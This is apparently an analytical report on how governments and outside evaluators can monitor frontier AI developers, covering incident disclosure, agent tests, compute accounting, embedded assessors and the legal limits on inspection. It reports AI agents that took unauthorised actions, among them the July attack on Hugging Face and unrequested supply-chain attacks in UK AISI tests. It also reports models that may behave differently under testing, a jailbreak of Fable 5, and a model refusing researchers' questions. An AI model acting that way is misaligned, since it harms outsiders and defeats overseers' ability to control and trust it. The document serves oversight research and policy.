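In November, several large American organisations had computer failures, and the homeland security secretary said that an unnamed contact suspected superintelligent AI was the cause. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* found no evidence for this. The Federal Aviation Administration's problem followed the installation of a router, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. The article also repeats a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions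 of dollars in damage. Amodei knows a lot about what unreleased models can do, but his forecast is weaker evidence of danger than an actual incident would be.

### How long disclosure took

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When it told victims or officials | When the public learned | Would a monitor have shortened the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July; Hugging Face had already told law enforcement | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Probably, by connecting the earlier warnings |
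| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | Later, from Australia's prime minister | Yes, by about a month, with a reporting deadline |
| New South Wales bushfire data | June | During the search of old records | By October | October | Perhaps, by requiring an earlier search |
| Anthropic's first three breaches | From April | By 30 July | 30 July at the latest | 30 July | Perhaps, by checking how the tests were set up |
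| OpenAI's training run | 20 September | Within minutes | By 25 September | By 25 September | Hardly; stopping the run was the slow part |
| ChatGPT users' images | OpenAI has not said | By October | OpenAI can't identify the users | October | Impossible to judge without the date |

A reporting deadline can shorten only the time between discovering an incident and reporting it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about seven weeks to find the intrusion and another five to report it. A 72-hour rule like New York's would have cut the total from 84 days to roughly 50. To cut it further, OpenAI would have had to search its records sooner or notice what the agent was doing as it happened.

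Faster reports will also contain more mistakes. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how the companies revised their accounts of the July attack. For example, OpenAI later said that some other incidents were separate and that its Astra model was not involved. Officials who want early notice should accept a short first report and let the developer correct it without penalty.

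The Decoder reports that METR has proposed having independent researchers investigate the causes of serious incidents, including whether the model learned to misbehave in particular training runs. METR thinks such an investigation might take weeks or months, and suggests publishing the basic facts first.

### What the tests add

UK AISI's tests matter because they don't depend on what developers say about themselves. Cross reports that agents in one AISI study took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 14%. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reports that agents running on Mythos 5 and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions during security evaluations.

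A later UK AISI test measured how often an agent attacked targets it hadn't been told to attack. The test was simulated, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A more capable model may finish more of the attacks it begins, so the difference doesn't prove that Astra starts them more often.

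UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra but published this result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing it. UK AISI may well have told OpenAI sooner. The result is indirect evidence for monitoring. It shows that government testers can find a dangerous tendency with only a developer's consent, but also that the public may hear about it late.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model "Critical", the top level for cyber capability on OpenAI's own scale, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. A company has little reason to invite restrictions by exaggerating a danger, though it may also want to advertise how powerful its product is. The rating describes what the model could do and gives little evidence of how often it would do it, but it would help a monitor decide which models to look at first.

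Anthropic has given a "low" rating to the risk of misalignment, meaning that its models pursue aims their developers did not intend. That rating could be consistent with the four breaches if they came from badly set-up tests rather than a general tendency. Without the underlying evidence, officials cannot know whether OpenAI would also rate the same risk as "low".

### Sceptical readings

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies". In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he calls the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a company culture that puts growth before safety. He doubts the machines' independence, but not the danger. If he is right, laws against careless business conduct might be enough, as Clayton and Teachout argue. But his lawsuit came four months after the attack,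 and one of its main complaints is that OpenAI would not explain what had happened. On his account, inspectors could simply check whether the company follows its own safety policies.

One Hugging Face investigator also played down the incident, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. IBTimes UK reports that the agents opened only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests. These are good reasons not to describe the agents as malicious, but they matter less to the argument about accidents, which requires only that a developer's mistakes can harm outsiders.

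OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. In its later experiments, models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its commercial products. If that result holds up, the July attack is a poor guide to how released models behave. It is still relevant to models in research, which often run without those protections. The 80 or more losses of control also make it hard to accept OpenAI's claim that the combination is rare.

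An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem that every major developer has identified. The complaint is fair as a point about the evidence, though not necessarily about the law. OpenAI has published more about its failures than its rivals have, and a developer that never searched its old records would look safer than one that did. The number of disclosed incidents therefore can't show which company is the most dangerous. Requiring all developers to search their records and report what they find would make the comparison fairer and stop putting the most thorough companies at a disadvantage.

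None of the known incidents involved a developer's staff planning mass harm. The closest case to a hostile insider is an OpenAI engineer whom police arrested in October on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executives' conference room. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, citing Reuters, reports that the engineer had been in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family. Sources also told Reuters that employees had warned for years that too many people could read internal documents. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems.

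If the allegations are true, they support inspecting how developers vet staff and control access. Neither the allegations nor the events of 2026 as a whole support the fear that a developer's leaders might seize power. Those events also provide little evidence against it, because a model secretly loyal to the leaders would give nobody a reason to file an incident report.

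## What monitors can detect and what they miss

An incident report covers only what somebody at the developer noticed. To learn more, officials can measure how much computing the developer uses, test its models, or hear from people who work there. Computing is the easiest to measure but reveals the least about danger. Insiders can explain far more, though the developer strongly influences what they may say.

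### Computing power

The training compute of a language model is approximately:

6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's internal numbers, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. To predict one token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so for them the formula should count only that fraction.

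Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters (2 × 10¹¹) on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10¹³). The training takes 6 × 2 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than twice the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but about a quarter of the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws. The developer would have to notify the European Commission about this model, but not California.

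Officials can also estimate from the hardware how much training a developer could do. If one AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training, 100,000 of them perform 4 × 10¹⁹. They would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and could train the model in the example in a week. Over a year, the same chips could complete twelve runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. If their owner reported only two, officials would have reason to ask what the chips were doing for the other ten months. There might be an innocent explanation, since serving customers also takes a lot of computing.

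*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should pay attention to computing power because it is unusually easy to monitor. Large clusters are hard to hide, chips can be counted, and very few companies make the best ones. The paper's suggestions include an international register of AI chips and a requirement that developers and cloud companies report very large training runs.

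A developer could lie in such a report. To detect this, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on, and that the developer keep records of its training runs. An inspector would select some chips, read their fingerprints and ask for the records that account for them, then repeat small parts of the training to check that the records were genuine.

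The inspector would need to examine relatively few chips. If a hidden run used 1% of a developer's chips, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one chip from that run. This assumes the chips in the hidden run held readable fingerprints and every chip was on the inspector's list. Shavit would also track chips from the factory onwards, because sampling can't find a cluster missing from the inspector's list.

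*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches to verification. Some rely on security features inside the chips or on separate devices attached to them, and others rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them. For now, a government that wants to check a developer's figures would probably have to use cruder evidence, such as chip sales and electricity use.

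Even an accurate compute figure becomes less informative over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that continued, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today would take less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and a newcomer could then reach it without crossing either threshold.

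The computing used in training after pretraining is also harder to count. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from rewards for the good ones. California's law counts this computing, but a monitor who sees only chip activity would struggle to distinguish a model generating practice attempts from one answering customers. Developers can also make a system more capable with little extra training compute by training a small model on a larger one's answers or letting a finished model work longer on each problem.

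Computing data would not have exposed the attack on Hugging Face either. Running 1,200 agents takes only a small share of OpenAI's computing power, and a record of chip use doesn't show whose servers an agent is attacking. A compute threshold is an easy way to decide which developers to examine more closely, but officials need other evidence to judge whether a model is dangerous.

### Tests

A test can prove that a model is able to do something, such as break into a realistic copy of a company's network, at least under the conditions of the test. A failed test is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a better prompt, more time or an extra tool might have changed the result.

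It is harder to show that a model won't do something than to show that it can. Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and it never misbehaves. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a model given 100,000 tasks a day would misbehave about 300 times a day. To rule out a rate above one in a million, testers would need about three million clean runs, and the runs would have to resemble real work.

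In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is hard to know whether test results apply outside the settings that testers used. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to a system with tools, and then to many agents working together. The July attack involved many agents working together. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested, which makes a clean result less reassuring.

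OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model it had trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. The original results alone would have misled a government official as much as they misled OpenAI.

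Tests are still useful despite these limits. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models that cheat at their tasks are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond the task. Government testers have also found faults that developers could fix, including CAISI's discovery of security flaws in an OpenAI product, according to the company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. For a question as specific as whether an outsider can get past a safeguard, a successful attempt is close to the strongest possible evidence.

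Testers also need time, which developers don't always give them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days but received only four. Several evaluators have adopted a standard stating that at least 20 are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the developers' bargaining power and wants the law to set the terms. A legal minimum would help, because evaluators that turn down a rushed test may lose the work to less demanding competitors.

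### Staff who speak up

Employees can tell outsiders what to look for, although the developer can fire them. They know which warning a team dismissed and which internal test gave an embarrassing result, neither of which would appear in computing records or an outsider's test.

In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI had told him in person that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, but had given no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

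Balesni says the company told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. In an open letter, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They warned that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak freely.

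OpenAI rejects this account. Its statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, says that an investigation found the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what their letter described. OpenAI also says that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it remained committed to bringing in outside assessors.

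The public statements don't settle who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while giving an investigator useful information. Either way, other employees who don't know exactly what they may tell METR have good reason to tell it less.

The law might not protect her either, since California's SB 53 covers reports to officials and managers but not to METR. Extending that protection to reports made to assessors the developer has invited would be a fairly small change. Until then, a developer could at least put in writing what its staff may share with each assessor.

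### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, with access to some of its internal systems or staff, and so depends less on an employee taking a personal risk. Anthropic announced the first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access "comparable to an employee's". The evaluators would watch models in training, follow decisions about how to build and use them, and speak directly to staff. Anthropic said many details were still undecided.

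If Anthropic keeps that promise, Accenture could check whether the company follows its own safety rules, which no test of a model can show. But critics doubt that Accenture is independent enough. Anthropic pays for the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. The two already run a joint business group that sells AI to companies, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

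On the day Anthropic announced its evaluation deal with Accenture, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions. Frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. Anthropic says that money for evaluation should eventually come from governments or a shared fund. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the deal is not exclusive, so Anthropic can also bring in other evaluators.

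OpenAI had already tried a short version. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers worked on OpenAI's devices and that staff accompanied them on site. They found several weaknesses, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards. METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a summary from which the company could remove sensitive material. The evaluators could not reveal what it had removed.

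The November 2026 agreements are longer and more open. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors and includes rules on conflicts of interest. Each assessor has a different task, and none examines the whole company. The table compares them with Accenture.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Models, their safeguards and whether they behave as intended | Comparable to an employee's, as Anthropic describes it | Anthropic pays, and the two companies do other business |
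| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI chooses which staff they meet and may withhold or redact some information |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records | One run; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
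| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks on site, with selected models, tests and results | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the work a pilot with "scoped rules of access". According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not just because the information looks bad. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI decides which ones it can interview.

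Apollo can publish important information from an OpenAI employee only if it can verify it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. This may protect the public from office rumours, but it also gives OpenAI a partial veto over what its staff reveal. The veto is partial because Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how redactions affect its conclusions, so readers can at least see where its evidence stops. In the summer, METR and Redwood did not have the right to explain the effect of redactions.

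Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that an investigation can't be independent if its subject has the final say on much of what the investigators see. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI itself concedes part of the point, acknowledging in a footnote that METR's study is narrower than the one METR had proposed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its review will cover tests for deception and manipulation, among other behaviours. The review won't establish whether OpenAI acts on the results, though a second study planned for early 2027 would look at how they affect decisions to release a model.

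OpenAI replies that it is sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models. It told NPR, in a statement republished by Boise State Public Radio, that assessors can ask to meet employees who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four studies checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This is the most serious gap for a government, because the White House Accord relies on outside auditors to make that check, and OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the accord.

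### The dispute over Apollo's access

Within three weeks of their agreement, OpenAI and Apollo were disputing the scope of the assessment. Alexander Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, wrote in early December that OpenAI understood the assessment to cover only part of one model's training. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, accused him of misrepresenting what was only the initial access. Chen said the assessors had data from the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with monitoring systems and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused.

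Whether Apollo's access is sufficient depends on the four claims it is assessing: that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers' control, that demanding tests don't provoke them to try, that they haven't tried during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo could learn a lot about the first claim from the records of one training run, but it would learn very little about the third, which requires records of what models did during internal use.

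EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, think OpenAI's limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. An inconclusive report would still be useful if it explained which records were missing. But a company could point to the assessment as proof of openness, and most people would never read the list of missing records.

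The nuclear inspectors described earlier don't have this problem, because the law gives them the same access as employees and the plant can't renegotiate it. Apollo's strongest remedies are to complain in public or leave, and both are awkward for an organisation that needs OpenAI's cooperation to do its research. A state that relied on Apollo's report would depend on terms it had no part in setting.

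### Whether the monitors have the skills

Governments could send their own staff instead, if they had enough of them. CAISI's budget of $10 million would pay for about 20 people at $500,000 each, including salaries, computing and all other costs. The ordinary federal pay scale also stops at a little under $200,000 a year, and a frontier developer can offer an experienced researcher several times that. CAISI can still attract people who care about public service or want to see how several developers work, but it will find it harder to keep them if their jobs are insecure.

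CAISI was very insecure in June 2026. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staff member who says he isn't speaking for OpenAI, describes reports that CAISI's staff were under a stop-work order during much of that spring's alarm over new models and could not even talk to other agencies. He also writes that nobody he knows in the administration has experience of frontier AI. That is one critic's impression, but the centre lost two directors in a year, so it is easy to believe that it has lost knowledge too.

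Britain is better placed. UK AISI says it employs more than 100 technical staff, some of them from leading developers, and has advertised senior research posts at up to about £145,000 a year. That is high for the British civil service but well below what the companies can pay. UK AISI's published tests of unauthorised actions by agents suggest that these salaries attract people with real expertise, but its staff can examine only what developers agree to show them. The European Commission has legal powers, but their usefulness depends on the people it can hire to exercise them.

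Private evaluators draw on the same small pool of experts. NPR cites an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. METR takes no payment from AI developers, but it has disclosed that it uses their models for free, shares a research centre with some of their staff, and has employees whose close friends or partners work for the developers. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence for similar reasons.

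Excluding everyone with such ties might leave a government with very few people who could understand a training run. It would probably do better to require disclosure, keep people off cases that involve a former employer, and have them work alongside specialists in security and accident investigation. Public employees with a security clearance can also compare a model's answers with secret knowledge about weapons, which outsiders can't easily do.

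Even a larger staff could not read everything. The three investigators of the July attack had six days, but reading all 70,000 of the agents' messages and files at one minute each would have taken them about ten working weeks. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that the AI tools they relied on often produced output that was wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Inspectors will have to use such tools anyway, because the volume of records is growing much faster than any agency can recruit. They can limit the harm from errors by reading a random sample of the records themselves and counting how often the tools were wrong.

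## Rights, trade secrets and misuse by the state

Some records inspectors might want to read concern people outside the company. Suppose an inspector suspects that a developer's filters fail to stop customers from using its chatbot to plan cyberattacks, and asks for the chatbot's logs. The logs contain the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, many of whom have asked about their illnesses, marriages or legal troubles. Both the company and its users have rights at stake, and the company may defend its users' rights less vigorously than its own.

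### Inspections and warrants in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant refused to let housing inspectors in without a warrant. The Supreme Court sided with him but made such warrants easy to get. Inspectors needed only a reasonable plan for inspecting the area, based for example on the age of the buildings, and did not have to suspect anything about his particular flat. *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) applied similar rules to workplace safety inspectors after an Idaho plumbing and electrical business turned one away.

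The Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court allowed the search because the state had a substantial interest in regulating junkyards, inspections had to be unannounced to be effective, and the law set out what owners should expect and limited when and what officers could search.

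*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) is closer to the chatbot case because it concerned a business's records of its customers. The city required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, and police could arrest a hotelier who refused. The Court struck down the rule because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. It also said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor, guns, mines and junkyards.

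Frontier AI has little history of inspection, so a government would have trouble adding it to the list of industries that can be inspected without a warrant. The government could argue that AI is more dangerous than hotels, but it hardly needs the exception. With about ten developers to inspect, getting a warrant for each visit under a published plan would be a small burden. If developers had to keep records for a fixed period, there would be much less need for surprise inspections. To get the logs, the inspector would probably use a subpoena, which the developer could ask a judge to narrow before handing anything over.

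### Trade secrets and compelled speech

The Constitution also forbids the government from taking private property without paying for it. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) held that a trade secret can be property of this kind. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to get permission to sell pesticides, and objected when the agency used the data to assess rivals' products and planned to disclose some of it. The ruling depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After 1978 the law set out how the agency would use companies' data, and Monsanto could not claim a taking because it had accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell.

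AI developers need no licence, so they have not agreed to give up trade secrets in exchange for one. In a 2015 case about raisins, the US Supreme Court said that selling ordinary produce was not a special government benefit, so the government could not make farmers give up property in return for it. If a law forced developers to reveal training methods and then let officials share them with rivals, the government might therefore have to pay large sums in compensation. Confidential inspection is much safer legally, and federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority already face dismissal and up to a year in prison. But compensation would be a poor remedy if a valuable algorithm leaked, because the developer could never make it secret again.

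A reporting duty also compels a company to speak. Courts usually allow the government to require plain facts about a product, but they are stricter when it demands opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report publicly on how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. The number of times a developer lost control of an agent looks like a plain fact, so a duty to report it would be harder to challenge than a duty to publish an essay on how likely the developer thinks a catastrophe is. The logs already exist, so handing them over involves little compelled speech.

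### The users' conversations

Chatbot users have less legal protection than they might expect. The Supreme Court held in the 1970s that the Constitution does not protect the privacy of records people give to a bank or the phone numbers they dial. It narrowed this rule somewhat in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which generally requires a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location history. A year of chatbot conversations is at least as revealing. A 1986 statute restricts what communications providers may give the government, but Congress wrote it long before chatbots existed, and courts have not settled how far it covers them.

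Chatbot users' best argument may come from *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state the names of their major donors. California had said it would keep the names confidential, but it accidentally posted nearly 2,000 confidential forms online. The Court struck down the rule because the state collected names from every charity and hardly ever used them to start an investigation. An agency that copied every chatbot conversation in case some proved useful would invite the same objection, at least where the conversations revealed people's politics or associations.

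Courts have already ordered smaller disclosures. In a copyright lawsuit by the *New York Times* and others, judges required OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Earlier in the case, a judge had made OpenAI keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. Removing names helps, but a reader could sometimes still identify people from how they describe their jobs, families and illnesses.

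The inspector in the example needs far fewer than 20 million conversations. If she reads 3,000 chosen at random and finds no failure of the filters, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about one conversation in 1,000 contains one. She could read them on the developer's premises, with names removed, and take no copies. To look for very rare failures, she could write attacks herself and test whether the filters stop them. Neither method would identify a particular dangerous customer, but that is a job for the police and should require evidence about that customer.

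Safety measures can create records that the state may seek. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards. That is a good reason to keep the data, but a government can demand any conversation that a company has not deleted.

### European limits

The European Court of Human Rights extends the right to respect for one's home to some business premises. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), it ruled against France because competition inspectors had raided construction companies and seized documents without a court's permission. European Union law requires any interference with rights to be proportionate. The measure must be suited to its aim, there must be no less intrusive measure that would work as well, and the harm must not outweigh the benefit.

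The EU's Court of Justice applied this test in 2014 when it struck down a law that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications. The law covered people without even a remote connection to crime. A request for all of a developer's chatbot logs would probably fail for the same reason, since a random sample could be enough to answer the question about the filters. The AI Act requires the European Commission to state the purpose of a request, so a court can compare the demand with that purpose.

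European law also limits what inspectors may look for. Before searching the German railway company Deutsche Bahn, the Commission told its inspectors about a second suspicion that its formal decision did not mention. They found documents about it, and the Commission ordered further inspections. The Court of Justice annulled the later orders in 2015. If the same limit applied to AI, an official checking a developer's filters could not search for evidence of a user's tax fraud.

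### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The most drastic American action against a developer so far took its products off the market, whereas the cases above concern officials who want to inspect something. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems.

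At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick cited laws that let the government control civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but he did not explain why these two models needed controlling.

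CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the US order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected the same day. Officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws found in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new frontier model releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts".

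Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was testing its own product, though an outsider with the report could repeat the tests fairly easily.

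The government did have a case. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile users could get past the safeguards. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials had a report of a bypass in a three-day-old model and could not immediately know how extensive it was, so a pause of a few days to find out would have been easy to defend.

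The order they chose addressed this fear poorly. It had no end date, and it left Americans free to use a jailbreak that American criminals could exploit as well as foreign ones. Export law may have been the quickest power available, since Executive Order 14409, signed ten days earlier, had created no power to license models.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, officials at the testing centre CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the order is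 harder to justify.

*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also lists earlier access to some models and their safeguards, and computing power for official tests. Noqta (2026), a small technology site, reports that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic may have wanted closer cooperation anyway, but access is hard to call fully voluntary when a company expands it to get its best product back.

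The public record does not show whether officials had other intelligence about the models, or whether they considered simply asking Anthropic to block the technique. Bove cites a Politico report that officials had asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Officials had access to Fable, because the US government had helped test its safeguards before release, but no published rule specified which findings would justify stopping it.

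The delay was also expensive. Dean Ball, who has a tie to OpenAI, writes in Hyperdimensional that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up. If that period lasts three months, an 18-day delay takes up a fifth of it.

### The Pentagon and the supply chain

The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models for classified work, and in autumn 2025 it asked to use them for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the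 models without restrictions.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a risk under two laws. One is a defence procurement statute aimed at sabotage by an "adversary". The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product.

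The Pentagon argues that a commander can't depend on software whose maker claims a say in lawful operations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that officials feared loss of life if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and that it had already refused questions from researchers at another agency. Anthropic replied that the agency had been using the commercial version and that the company had fixed the problem. Officials also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for a think tank close to Trump, says that a company may decline the government's business, but that the Pentagon must be able to count on a supplier for critical missions.

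A Pentagon spokesman quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. This does not fully answer Anthropic, whose chief executive had written that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If some of those are still legal, a promise to obey the law would not rule them out. The court records described here do not show that the Pentagon planned any such programme, nor do they establish what each side would have counted as "mass surveillance".

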